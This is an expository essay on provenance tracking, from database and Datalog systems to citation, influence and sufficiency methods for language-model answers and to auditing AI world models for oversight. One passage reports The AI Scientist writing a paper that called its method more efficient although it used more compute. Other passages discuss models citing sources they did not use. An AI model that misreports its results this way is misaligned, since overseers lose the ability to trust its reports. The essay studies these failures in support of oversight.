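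Depth also matters because a parallel computer can evaluate a shallow circuit faster. The circuit with mn gates has a depth of about n log n. Another circuit for the same rules has a depth of log² n, but it needs about n³ log n gates.

### Keeping the whole record

Systems differ in how much they record while the rules run and how much they leave until somebody asks:

| Kept from the run | Computed on request | Example |
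|---|---|---|
| the whole record, as a graph or circuit | values in any suitable semiring | ORCHESTRA, ProvSQL |
| a rule number and a height for each derived fact | one derivation tree | Soufflé |
| no provenance | witnesses, one at a time | search with a SAT solver |
| the most probable derivations | a probability, and how it depends on the sources | Scallop |

In a conference talk, Tannen put ORCHESTRA's overhead at about 30% but described no experiment behind the figure. The figure would be hard to check now. According to Sen and colleagues, ORCHESTRA no longer compiles because some of the software it needs was on servers that have since disappeared. Several other provenance systems from that period run only on obsolete versions of the database PostgreSQL.

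ProvSQL, which extends current versions of PostgreSQL, stores provenance as a circuit. It identifies each gate by a hash (a short code computed from an input) of the operation and the identifiers of the results it combines. Repeating a query on the same data therefore produces the same identifiers, and their gates are already stored.

Sen and colleagues tried three ways of storing the circuit. They first put it in a database table, but queries that wrote to the table at the same time interfered with each other. Next they kept it in shared memory, but this was too small for large circuits, and a crash could erase them. The current version appends gates to files outside the database, and the operating system keeps the most-used parts in memory.

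In 2025 tests on the standard business benchmark TPC-H, using databases of 1 to 10 gigabytes on a desktop computer with 64 gigabytes of memory, queries overall took two to three times as long with provenance as without. For most queries, this ratio hardly changed as the database grew. In one case, the overhead disappeared at 8 gigabytes because rewriting the query happened to make the optimizer choose a better plan. A query that computes eight totals and averages over the largest table ran out of memory on databases larger than 2 gigabytes.

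ProvSQL is limited more by which queries it supports than by its speed. Only 6 of the benchmark's 22 queries ran without changes, so Sen and colleagues added 5 modified queries and 18 of their own. ProvSQL also doesn't support recursive queries, so it can't handle food chains. When it can't track a query correctly, it displays an error message, which is much better for an auditor than an incomplete record that looks complete.

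Some overhead seems unavoidable when capturing provenance. *Data Flow Control* (2026) distinguishes logical capture, which carries provenance through the query in extra columns, from physical capture, which reduces the overhead by reusing data structures that the query already builds. ProvSQL, which adds a column of identifiers, is an example of logical capture.

Circuits save time only if the provenance expressions have parts in common. *SPARQLcirc* (2026) reports tests on 10.9 million triples, facts that each link two things by a named relation. With one plan, building a circuit took 2.6 times as long as NPCS, an earlier method that collects provenance with a single query. With another plan, which factors the expressions, it took 4.3 times as long. The answers in this benchmark had little in common, and merging identical subexpressions did not reduce the median size of a record.

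However, most of the extra time was a fixed overhead per query. With ten times as many triples, the plain query took 3.9 times as long, while the simpler circuit plan took 1.5 times as long.

### Rebuilding a derivation tree

Soufflé, a Datalog engine for very large analyses, stores much less. It adds two numbers to each derived fact (Zhao, Subotić and Scholz, 2020, *Debugging Large-scale Datalog*). One identifies the rule that derived the fact, and the other is the height of the shallowest derivation tree found so far. If the engine later finds a shallower tree, it overwrites both numbers.

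For "cat, gray", Soufflé would store Zack's rule and a height of 1. When somebody asks for an explanation, it searches for an animal y such that Sue has noted that cats eat y and Val has noted that y is gray. If a condition in the rule is itself a derived fact, its height must be less than the conclusion's, so the search can't loop. Repeating the search for each derived fact rebuilds the whole tree.

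Zhao and colleagues tested this on two demanding programs, running each on eight processor threads. Doop has about 850 rules and works out which objects each variable in a Java program may refer to, deriving up to about 26 million facts. Ddisasm has 1,020 rules and turns compiled software back into assembly code, deriving between 12 and 285 million facts. The figures below are average ratios to the same run without provenance:

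| Program | Inputs | Running time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doop, simpler analysis | 11 Java programs | 1.24 | 1.44 |
| Doop, more precise analysis | 11 Java programs | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| Ddisasm | 13 compiled programs | 1.39 | 2.60 |

In the worst case, the running time of Ddisasm rose from 340 to 750 seconds and its memory use from 24 to 82 gigabytes. Most of the extra memory went to indexes that speed up the later searches, since each index holds another copy of the facts. Even so, this method uses far less memory than the obvious alternative of storing, with each fact, the facts that directly produced it, which took up to 100 times as much memory in a small test with 2,000 facts.

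Rebuilding a tree takes less than a millisecond per node on average, but a tree can be too large to read in full. Some of Doop's trees were more than 300 levels high, and the top 20 levels alone could contain over 15,000 nodes. Soufflé therefore displays a few levels at a time, and the user chooses which branch to follow.

If a user wants only one value per fact, such as its lowest price, the engine can compute it during the run. Ramusat and colleagues modified Soufflé to do this with a method similar to a shortest-path search. At each step, it finalizes the fact with the best value so far. This is safe in absorptive semirings whose values can all be ranked from best to worst. Using more sources can't improve a value in these semirings, so no later derivation can beat the finalized one.

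The running time was about four times that of plain Soufflé on a synthetic dataset with non-recursive rules. On a real knowledge base, the overhead increased with the size of the result. With this method, Zack also can't compute the provenance once and evaluate it later, so he has to run the rules again if Sue raises her prices.

### Searching for witnesses on request

A system can also record nothing during the run and look for witnesses when somebody questions a conclusion. Deciding whether a given set is a witness is NP-complete for some recursive rules, but SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, often handle such problems well. Calautti, Livshits and colleagues (2024), in *Computing the Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries via SAT Solvers*, apply one in four steps:

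1. Collect every rule application that could contribute to the conclusion, directly or indirectly.
2. Write a logical formula whose solutions are the unambiguous derivations of the conclusion, those in which each fact has only one derivation.
3. Have the solver find a solution, and report the source facts in it as a witness.
4. Add a condition that excludes this witness, and repeat step 3 until there are no more solutions.

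For "cat, gray", the solver might return {p, r} first and {q, t} second. A third attempt would fail, which proves that the list is complete.

Calautti and colleagues (2023) timed this approach on a four-rule program that determines what each pointer in a piece of software may point to. They used databases of 68,000 to 6.8 million facts and picked five conclusions at random from each. On a laptop, the first two steps took seconds for databases of up to 680,000 facts, and between half a minute and a minute for the two largest. Almost all of this time was spent collecting the rule applications. After these steps, the solver usually found each new witness in less than a millisecond.

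The search stopped after 10,000 witnesses or five minutes. Some limit like this is necessary because listing the billion routes through the layered network, at a millisecond each, would take 12 days.

An auditor loses little when ambiguous derivations are left out. Calautti and colleagues prove that one can rebuild any derivation tree, without adding source facts, so that each fact has a single derivation. Every minimal witness therefore has an unambiguous tree. If the search finishes, it lists every minimal witness, and the auditor can discard any larger set that contains one.

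### Keeping the best few derivations

Scallop is a language for running Datalog rules on uncertain facts, including facts from a neural network. Users choose how it annotates these facts. Scallop's *Provenance Types* describes one option that tracks all derivations and computes exact probabilities, and another that needs less computation and keeps only the k most probable derivations, for a k the user sets. The documentation ranks the options by how much computation they need but gives no timings.

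Scallop can also compute *gradients*, which measure how much the probability of a conclusion would change if the probability of each source changed slightly. Suppose a neural network identifies the prey in Sue's photographs and supplies the probability of p. If somebody tells the system that Zack's conclusion was wrong, training can use the gradient to adjust the network, even though nobody has labeled the photograph.

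Take the entry "cat, mouse" in Zack's table of recorded meals, with the record pr + ps. As before, p has a probability of 0.5 and r and s have 0.9 each. Here is what happens if the system keeps only one of the two equally probable derivations, say pr:

| | Both derivations | Only pr |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.495 | 0.45 |
| Gradient for p | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Gradient for r | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Gradient for s | 0.05 | 0 |

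The probability is only slightly too low, but the gradients for Val's notes are badly wrong. Either note is enough to support the conclusion, so each should have little influence. With only pr, the gradient for r is ten times too large and the gradient for s is zero, so training on this example would never adjust s.

Another of Scallop's options avoids storing derivations by treating alternatives as independent. This method gave the incorrect value 0.6975 for the same entry. The documentation presents the method's two operations as a semiring, although they don't satisfy the distributive law.

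### What a shortened record hides

If the rules have no negation, any derivation that a system shows is valid, even if the system has left out others. For example, with k = 1 and the notes' original confidence scores as probabilities, Scallop would keep only the more probable derivation of "cat, gray", the one about rats. Soufflé would also show just one tree, about either mice or rats.

An auditor who saw only {q, t} could rightly conclude that these two notes suffice to support "cat, gray", but would wrongly conclude that withdrawing t removes all its support. Minimal-depth records can cause the same error. The auditor would also calculate a resilience of 1 instead of 2 and would find no uses of r when looking for them.

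So a shortened record can show that a conclusion has support, but not that it has lost its support. To check whether "cat, gray" can still be derived without t, the auditor should rerun the rules with t removed, which takes only polynomial time and doesn't require a list of witnesses.

Checking whether a suspect source r contributed to a conclusion requires a complete list of sources. The first step of the SAT method provides this list by collecting every rule application that could contribute to the conclusion. If r is not among the source facts in that collection, no derivation used it. An overseer can therefore read a few derivations as an explanation and use the full list to rule sources out.

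## Records of inferences drawn by language models

A system can write a provenance polynomial only because it has the rule, which determines when to multiply tokens and when to add them. Suppose that, instead of using a rule, Zack pastes both notebooks into a prompt and asks a language model whether cats eat anything gray. The model answers yes. It produces this answer through a long series of arithmetic operations on the whole text at once, with no join or union that a system could annotate. No step marks p and r as used together, or q and t as an alternative to them.

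Logs don't supply the missing record of how a model reached its conclusions. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) discusses The AI Scientist, a program that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. One of the program's papers reported more efficient training, although the new method had needed 23% more arithmetic operations and 18% more time. The logs contained the code and the measurements, but not why the program counted higher accuracy as efficiency. Outside evaluators spent hours reconstructing what had happened. To record such a step, someone has to infer it from the model's output or test for it by running the model again.

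### Retrieved, cited, sufficient and influential sources

"The sources of the answer" can mean four different things. Suppose the model answers Zack's question with "yes" and cites p and r:

| Sources | How to find them | For Zack's question |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | log the text that went into the prompt | p, q, r, s, t |
| Cited | read the references in the answer | p, r |
| Sufficient | run the model on part of the text and see whether it gives the same answer | {p, r}, {q, t} and any larger set |
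| Influential | remove a source and see whether the answer changes | none, if we remove one note at a time |

The last two rows assume a model that reads the notes correctly. No note is influential. Without p, for example, the model can still answer yes because of the rats. By Meliou and colleagues' definition, p is an actual cause of the answer, but we would have to remove q or t as well to discover this. So a test that removes one source at a time can miss all the evidence for a conclusion that has two independent derivations.

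Only the sufficient sets show which notes jointly support a conclusion. A list of citations or influential sources, like lineage, does not group its entries this way.

### What a model cites

Citations are the record that most users see. Rasheed and colleagues distinguish provenance coverage, the share of claims that a reader can trace back to sources, from provenance soundness, the share of citations whose source supports the claim. A report could have perfect coverage even if none of its citations supported its claims.

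Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to list, after each sentence of its answer, the source sentences that support it. The model labels each link as quotation (the same or nearly the same wording), compression (a summary) or inference (a conclusion that the source supports but doesn't state). They first trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on annotated answers, then rewarded it for matching the reference answers and their provenance. They compared the result with 14 other models on 4,838 held-out questions.

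The trained model had an F1 score of 92 out of 100 for finding the right documents. (F1 combines the share of the model's citations that are correct with the share of correct citations that it found.) The score fell to 51 when the exact sentence and the label also had to match. That was still the best result, ahead of 45 for GLM-4.5 and 43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Another language model then graded the provenance from 0 to 5 for each kind of link:

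| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| GLM-4.5 | 4.13 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |

The gap between quotation and inference is large, but it combines citation errors with labeling errors. The grader took off marks when an answer lacked a label that the reference had, so a model could cite the right sentence and still lose points for calling an inference a compression. These models are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may do better.

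Even so, the models did best on quotations, which are the easiest for a reader to check because anyone can search for the words. To check an inference, the reader must know which sources jointly support it, and the GenProve format doesn't record this. If the model wrote that cats eat gray animals and listed p, q, r and t, all labeled "inference", the reader would have only the lineage of "cat, gray" with labels attached.

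Training a model to record provenance correctly can also make its answers worse. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only correct provenance, the provenance score rose from 51 to 60, but the answers moved much further from the reference answers.

### What changes the answer

A citation can point to the right document even if the model didn't use that document to produce its answer. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) tried to measure the difference between citing a document and using it. They tested the small model Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one document and come with a list of the right documents. For each question, the model received ten documents and could cite two. Over 7,405 questions, 53.53% of its answers were correct, while its citations scored 71.55% for agreement with the list. The model therefore often cited the right documents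 but gave a wrong answer, or one worded in a way that the scoring program didn't accept.

To estimate a document's influence, ProvenAI removes it, has the model answer again, and compares the two responses. The score runs from 0 to 1, with 80% of the weight on changes in the answer's words and 20% on changes in its citations. This step takes eleven runs per question, so Faizan and Alharthi switched it off for the full benchmark. Their evidence about influence comes from one worked example.

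When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two right documents. But ProvenAI classed only one of these as "used" and labeled the other a "hallucinated citation". It also classed as influential seven documents that the model had not cited. Faizan and Alharthi call this mismatch the citation-influence gap.

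The example is weak evidence for such a gap. The ten documents had an average influence score of 0.97, and since no score can exceed 1, none can be below about 0.65. Removing even the "hallucinated" citation must therefore have changed much of the response. The citation got that label because its score fell below ProvenAI's threshold, which is the median of the ten scores or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. Removing almost any of the documents changed almost the whole response, and unstable wording in a small model seems a likelier explanation for this than ten separate pieces of evidence.

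The test can also err in the other direction, by missing a document's influence. Removing a document might lower the probability of the model's next word from 0.9 to 0.6, but the word would still be the most probable one, so the printed answer would stay the same. Faizan and Alharthi want to compare the probabilities, which their software did not provide. That would help detect faint effects, but finding two documents that each make the other unnecessary would still require removing both.

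### What suffices for the answer

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) starts with the case of journalists who wanted to search more than 3,500 police cases, about 1.5 million pages, for the names of officers who had used force. A language model can extract the names, but checking one name may mean reading dozens of pages.

Lin and colleagues therefore look for a small part of the text from which the same model gives the same answer. They call such a part a *verifiable provenance*, and it is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. Their program, BLIP, needs no access to the inside of the model. It works in two phases:

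1. Split the text into 20 blocks and rank them by similarity to the question and answer. Add blocks in that order until the model gives the original answer from those blocks alone. If this takes too many blocks, switch to a binary search.
2. Delete sentences from what is left, singly or in batches that double in size, and run the model after each deletion. Put the sentences back if the answer changes. Stop when no sentence can go.

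If two answers differ in wording, a language model checks whether they mean the same thing. In a separate test on pairs of sentences, such checks were correct about 94% of the time.

The main tests used GPT-4o mini on five collections of documents, including scientific papers, legal contracts and medical texts, with 500 questions for each collection. With its recommended settings, BLIP returned between 3% and 11% of the text on average. The search cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the original question and took between 4 and 10 seconds. For the scientific papers, deleting one sentence at a time from the full text would have cost over 100 times as much as answering the question and taken more than two hours.

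Every set that BLIP returns reproduces the answer, because BLIP checks each set first. Simpler methods did much worse. When Lin and colleagues asked models to pick out the sentences behind an answer, those sentences reproduced it in 37% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. The most similar tenth of the text did so in 49% to 78%.

BLIP's sets included all the right rows for each of 200 questions about tables where those rows were known in advance. For at least 96% of the questions in each group, the sets contained nothing else. In a study, eight people rated the usefulness of BLIP's sets at 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity.

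BLIP's second phase resembles the one-at-a-time test for minimal witnesses, but passing the test guarantees less when a model replaces the rules. Under rules without negation, extra facts never remove a conclusion, so if no single source can be removed, no smaller subset is enough. Extra text can make a model lose an answer, so a smaller subset may still be enough. Lin and colleagues describe a four-sentence text in which the first sentence is enough by itself, and so are the first three together, but no other part is. BLIP would return all three. Such cases seem fairly uncommon, since adding random text to a minimal set preserved the answer 81% to 98% of the time across three models and three collections.

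They also state a theorem that rules these cases out if, from any sufficient set, one can reach the full text by adding one sentence at a time without losing the answer. This condition is too weak. Suppose the sufficient parts of a four-sentence text are {1}, {1, 4}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3}. The condition holds, and {1, 2, 3} passes the one-at-a-time test, even though sentence 1 alone is sufficient. The theorem does hold if adding text to a sufficient set never loses the answer.

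The method's usefulness also depends on the type of question. For the average of the numbers 1 to 5, the number 3 alone is a minimal set because it gives the same average, but that set is useless to a reader. Lin and colleagues recommend the method for questions that resemble queries without negation, where a small set of sources can support the answer in the ordinary sense. The method also suits totals and counts that only grow as text is added.

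BLIP can look for several minimal sets. Looking for five instead of one raises the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times the cost of answering the question. BLIP may not find every minimal set, so the answer may still have support when none of the sets it found remain. Soufflé's single derivation tree has the same limitation.

### Is a sufficient set a rationalization?

BLIP starts its search after the model has answered. The model may have based its "yes" on the notes about rats, while BLIP returns the notes about mice. A critic could call this a rationalization, because the reasons BLIP gives may be good but not the ones the model used. Lin and colleagues themselves say that the method reverse-engineers the answer. In one of their examples, which asks for the year a paper appeared, one of the minimal sets reproduces the answer without supporting it, because it is an entry in the paper's own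 reference list for a different work from the same year.

The reply is that a reader who wants to know whether cats eat gray animals needs notes that establish the answer, and p and r do so regardless of what happened inside the model. Similarly, we don't think less of a proof because the mathematician guessed the theorem years before proving it.

BLIP has already run the model on p and r alone, so Zack can replace the first answer with the one from that run. The model gave that answer without seeing the notes about rats, though it may have drawn on knowledge from its training.

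This defends the claim but gives little information about the model. Suppose Zack learns that Sue copied the rat note from somebody else's unpublished work, and he wants to know whether the model used the note in its first answer. Neither the set {p, r} nor a new run without the note can settle that. They are also not enough for someone who wants to predict how the model will handle the next notebook. Both people need evidence of influence, however hard it is to measure.

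A set that is sufficient for the model may not be sufficient for a person checking the claim. One set in the user study listed an officer as both "involved officer" and "reporting officer", which left it unclear whether he had used force. BLIP shortens the text, but the reader still has to judge whether the text supports the answer.

The reply also does not account for contrary evidence. Suppose page 3 of a police file names an officer and page 30 corrects the name. If the model misses the correction, it will give the same wrong answer from page 3 alone, and a reader who sees only that page will agree with it. A search for the smallest sufficient set need not return page 30, so the reader must look for conflicts in the rest of the file. Rasheed and colleagues propose a separate measure, contradiction transparency, for the share of conflicts between sources that a system reports.

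### Leaving the inference to rules

In another approach, the model reads and explicit rules decide whether the facts are enough. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) describes CERTIFY, a question-answering system that works this way. It uses Horn rules. Like Zack's rule, each derives one fact from a set of facts that must all hold. The *Horn closure* of some facts is everything one can derive from them by applying the rules until nothing new appears.

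One of the test questions asks which of two films, *Je Fais Le Mort* or *Red Roses, Red Lips, Red Wine*, has the director who was born later. CERTIFY handles it as follows:

1. A language model sees only the question and breaks it into requirements. Here they are the two directors, their two dates of birth, and a comparison that needs both dates.
2. The system searches for each requirement separately, using earlier answers to word later searches. Once it knows that Jean-Paul Salomé directed the first film, it looks for his date of birth.
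3. The model reads one passage at a time and says whether it states the required fact.
4. An entity check looks for passages about the wrong person. It accepts a passage if the words of its title appear in the requirement. Otherwise, it can ask the model again whether the passage is about exactly the right person or thing.
5. An ordinary program computes the Horn closure. If the closure contains the answer, the program removes superfluous passages and keeps the rest, with their derivation, as the certificate. If not, the system declines to answer and names the missing requirement.

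The certificate for this question has four passages. Salomé was born in 1960 and the other director, Paul Martin, in 1899. When Zhang and Sun removed Salomé's date of birth from the collection, CERTIFY gave no answer and reported that the date was missing, while three other systems still answered.

The rules distinguish "and" from "or". Zhang and Sun prove that a method which uses only pairwise links from each required fact to the conclusion cannot distinguish "a and b give c" from "a or b gives c". Such a method would not show whether one date of birth is enough. A flat list of sources has the same weakness.

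The certificate is one minimal witness under the rules and links the system has accepted. If the requirements and accepted links are correct, the passages in a certificate state every fact the question requires, and no passage is superfluous. If the search has also found the right passages and the model has linked them all correctly, CERTIFY will have a derivation and will decline to answer only when the entity check rejects a link.

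The answer can still be false despite the guarantee, because a passage may contain a mistake. The rules also account for less of the reasoning than one might expect, because a language model generates them and makes the final comparison. The closure establishes that both dates are present, and the model then judges which is later.

The assumptions held more often on the benchmark 2WikiMultiHopQA than on the harder MuSiQue. The search found all the right passages for 95% of questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 53% on MuSiQue. A second language model checked a sample of the links that passed the title check, and judged 97% correct on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 85% on MuSiQue. A wrong link can make a certificate look complete. When CERTIFY answered unanswerable questions, the second model found an incorrect link in 77% of cases on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 52% on MuSiQue.

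Zhang and Sun made these unanswerable questions by deleting evidence from the collection, so each answerable question has an unanswerable counterpart. The comparison below uses questions that the tested models could not answer from memory, and CERTIFY uses Qwen3-8B to read the passages. Search-R1 is a model trained to search for evidence until it can answer. In the middle column, a language model replaces the closure and makes the final decision from CERTIFY's links. Each cell gives the result for 2WikiMultiHopQA first, then MuSiQue.

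| | CERTIFY | Model decides on CERTIFY's links | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered | 44%, 23% | 48%, 24% | 94%, 86% |
| Unanswerable twins answered | 8%, 8% | 14%, 8% | 90%, 82% |
| Right decisions | 79%, 60% | 76%, 61% | 38%, 32% |

A decision is right if the system correctly answers an answerable question or refuses to answer its unanswerable twin, so a system that never answered would score 50%. CERTIFY is so cautious that it leaves more than half of the answerable questions unanswered. It also makes 17 to 22 model calls per question, compared with 4 for Search-R1.

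The closure itself adds little accuracy, as the middle column shows. Most of the gain comes from searching for one requirement at a time and checking each link. The closure does produce a decision that a second party can repeat without a model, and it gives the model less to read. On the questions that CERTIFY answered, the model was right 80% of the time when it read only the certificate's passages and derivation, and 57% when it read everything the search had found. The rationalization objection is weaker here because the system chooses the passages first, and the model then writes its answer from those passages alone.

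When Zhang and Sun replaced the small collections with 21 million Wikipedia passages, where many pages are about people with similar names, the share of right decisions fell to 64% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and to 50% on MuSiQue, no better than never answering. The closure made no such errors in 959 episodes of a text-based game, where the rules and facts were exact. It found every set of earlier moves that made an action possible under the game's rules, and never accepted a set that lacked a necessary move.

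## Auditing a world model's conclusions

An overseer who can only test an AI system's answers may learn that one of them is wrong, but not which others are wrong for the same reason. With the provenance of every conclusion, the overseer could work in both directions. A bad conclusion would lead back to the sources behind it, and a bad source would lead forward to everything that depends on it. The overseer could also find conclusions that rest on a single doubtful source before anyone acts on them. This is the case for auditing a world model by provenance, and it needs five premises:

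1. The system reaches its conclusions by explicit steps.
2. The record includes every dependency.
3. Each source is identifiable.
4. Querying the record costs little enough to be practical.
5. Overseers can judge the sources that the record leads them to.

Zack's table satisfies the first four because a database applies one known rule to five labeled notes. A world model that covers medicine or politics might satisfy none of them.

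### A world model that states its theories

Scientist AI, a design proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the first premise than ordinary language models do. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories that explain the data by causes and effects, written as logical statements in natural or formal language. Its inference machine would then use these theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

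The world model would approximate the *Bayesian posterior* over theories rather than choose a single theory. The posterior gives each theory a weight proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood (the probability of the data if the theory is true). The prior falls exponentially with the length of the theory, so a short theory gets more weight than a long one that fits the data equally well. The probability of an answer is the average of the probabilities the theories give it, weighted by the posterior.

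A user could ask why the system accepts a statement in an explanation, then question the reasons it gives, and keep questioning each further answer. But Bengio and colleagues expect the most precise answers to stay uninterpretable in general. Averaging over all theories takes too much computation, so the inference machine is a neural network that approximates the average. The researchers compare it to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges a real stream by intuition that is hard to put into words.

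*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. A neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, either directly or with the help of an Explainer that proposes intermediate statements. When the Explainer is used, the Predictor also assigns probabilities to the intermediate statements and averages over several samples of them. The system can return these statements with its answer, much like a proof sketch.

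This trace is only part of a provenance record. Its steps are explicit, but a neural network supplies the probability of each one. The leaves of a derivation tree are source facts, whereas the branches here end in estimates, and the trace does not show how those estimates depend on the training data. The 2026 paper also accepts that the network may hold beliefs that it cannot express as statements.

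However, the trace is arguably more than a story made up after the answer, because the probabilities of the intermediate statements feed into the answer and training penalizes probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. An explanation that merely looks plausible should therefore increase the training loss. This argument is based on the system's design and still needs to be tested on a trained system.

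### Evidence for and against a theory

Even a fully explicit Bayesian world model would need a different kind of record from Zack's. Suppose Zack wants to know whether Sue's cat hunts mostly mice or mostly rats, and at first considers the two theories equally probable. Sue finds a half-eaten mouse by the barn, which has a probability of 0.8 if the cat hunts mostly mice and 0.2 if mostly rats. Val finds gray fur in the cat's claws, which has a probability of 0.3 under the mouse theory (some mice are red) and 0.6 under the rat theory. The two findings are independent under either theory.

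| Findings used | Weight of mouse theory | Weight of rat theory | Probability of mouse theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| half-eaten mouse | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| gray fur | 0.15 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| both | 0.12 | 0.06 | 2/3 |

The mouse theory has a final probability of 2/3, but it would be 0.8 without the fur. A list of the theory's sources includes both findings, even though the fur counts against it. Minimal witnesses are worse, because an auditor who saw only the smallest sufficient set of findings would not learn about the fur. If Zack accepts any theory with a probability of at least 0.75, the half-eaten mouse is sufficient by itself, but adding the fur lowers the probability below that threshold.

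Most of the calculation looks like ordinary provenance. Let a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities of the two findings under the mouse theory, and b₁ and b₂ their probabilities under the rat theory. The equal priors cancel, and the mouse theory has the probability

a₁a₂ / (a₁a₂ + b₁b₂)

The top and bottom of this fraction are polynomials, but a semiring can't express the fraction itself because it has no division. Withdrawing a source also works differently. To ignore the fur, Zack has to set a₂ and b₂ to 1, so that the finding no longer favors either theory. Setting them to 0, as for a retracted note, would make the fraction 0/0.

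A system can still support an audit by storing the top and bottom of the fraction separately and dividing when somebody asks. With two theories, it can also record which theory each finding favors and how strongly. The half-eaten mouse is four times as probable under the mouse theory as under the rat theory, so it is 2 bits of evidence for the mouse theory. The fur is half as probable, so it is 1 bit against. That leaves 1 bit in favor, or odds of 2 to 1. The Shapley value also works if we allow negative shares. Averaged over the two possible orders of the findings, the half-eaten mouse raises the probability of the mouse theory by 0.317 and the fur lowers it by 0.15.

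Auditing is harder at scale because almost any observation shifts the weight of some theory, and every theory contributes to every answer. The full list of sources for one answer would therefore include nearly the whole dataset. An auditor would need the sources ranked, with contrary evidence marked.

A record of the data also can't reveal a theory that nobody considered. Perhaps the cat steals its food from an owl, and this theory gives the half-eaten mouse a probability of 0.8 and the fur 0.9. If all three theories start out equally probable, the probability of the mouse theory drops from 0.67 to 0.22, although the findings supporting it are the same two. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. It would then overlook no known theory, but it could still miss better ones, as scientists do.

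### Knowledge held in weights

Training mixes the contributions of all documents into the same weights, and training-data attribution is the attempt to separate them. As with deletion in databases, the obvious definition of a document's contribution is what changes when the model is retrained without it. *Under the Influence* (2026) lists practical problems with this approach. It takes one training run per document, which is infeasible for a large language model. The results also vary with the randomness of training, and the method tends to miss effects that documents have only as a group.

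*LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 training runs of GPT2-small, a tiny model by current standards, to measure the effect of removing each of 50 text sequences separately from a training set of 1,024. Each of 50 random seeds required one model trained on the full set and 50 models that each left out one sequence. Testing all 1,024 sequences this way would have taken 51,250 runs.

Most methods therefore estimate the effect from gradients, which describe how the weights would have to change to make a given text more probable. A document gets a high score if learning it would also have made the model's answer more probable. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such scores find the right documents. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on made-up facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. The model could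 not have learned these facts anywhere else, so the researchers knew which documents each one came from.

When each fact came from a single document, the method TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time, and EK-FAC did 70% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, a perfect method would put those 50 at the top of its ranking. TRAK placed fewer than 10% of them there, and EK-FAC placed 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. On a second task, in which the model learned rules for sorting objects, no gradient method found more than 32%. Simple keyword search did well on both tasks, though the made-up names and unusual words made the right documents easy to find.

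Yu and colleagues also found much of the cause of these poor results. The evidence in a document is usually in a few words, but the standard methods average over every word. The usual training loss makes this worse by multiplying each word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives the word. If the model has learned a fact well enough to give the key word a probability of 0.99, that word's gradient shrinks to a hundredth. Yu and colleagues used a loss without this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. The two changes raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading extra documents, a simple method's score rose from 1% to 100%.

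Attribution may therefore become good enough to find where a model learned an isolated fact. It may still not work for conclusions that draw on many subjects, in models trained on trillions of words. Its output is also still a ranking of documents, which doesn't show whether any one of 50 documents would have been enough to teach a fact. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is explanation, and that methods should be judged by whether they help people decide what to train on. This standard suits an overseer, who could use even an imperfect ranking to choose documents to inspect before the next training run.

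A developer can avoid part of the problem by keeping facts in an explicit store, as CERTIFY does with its passages, but the network that reads the store still relies on what it learned in training.

### Dependencies missing from the record

Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch*, tested what happens when the second premise fails. They built the Transactional Research Ledger, which tracks what the claims in AI-written research papers depend on. When somebody corrects a result, the ledger finds the claims, decisions and sentences that relied on it. It blocks the release of a paper while any sentence in it rests on an unsupported claim.

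A claim in the ledger has one or more support sets, plus any premises it needs in every case. In polynomial form, a record might be d(e₁e₂ + e₃), where d is a dataset that the results e₁, e₂ and e₃ all rely on. Kumar and colleagues point out that such records are the labels of an assumption-based truth maintenance system without nogoods.

They checked this by running four programs on the same revisions: a reference program, a Doyle-style TMS, a de Kleer-style TMS, and the ledger. Both TMSs agreed with the reference program on all 3,600 revisions, and the ledger agreed on 3,551. In 25 of the other 49 cases, the ledger reported no change because the sentence was already blocked. In the remaining 24, a wrong link between a result and a claim replaced the right one instead of being added to it.

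All four programs used the same list of links, so their agreement doesn't show what happens when the list is wrong. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues damaged the list on purpose and measured how many invalidated sentences the ledger still let through. With a perfect list, it let none through. The middle column below shows what each kind of damage could do to Zack's record for "cat, red", which should be ps.

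| Damage to the record | Possible record of "cat, red" | Invalidated sentences that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of true links missing | p | 17.2% |
| 10% of true links missing | p | 24.2% |
| every joint support split into separate supports | p + s | 57.1% |
| 10% false links added | ps + q | 23.4% |

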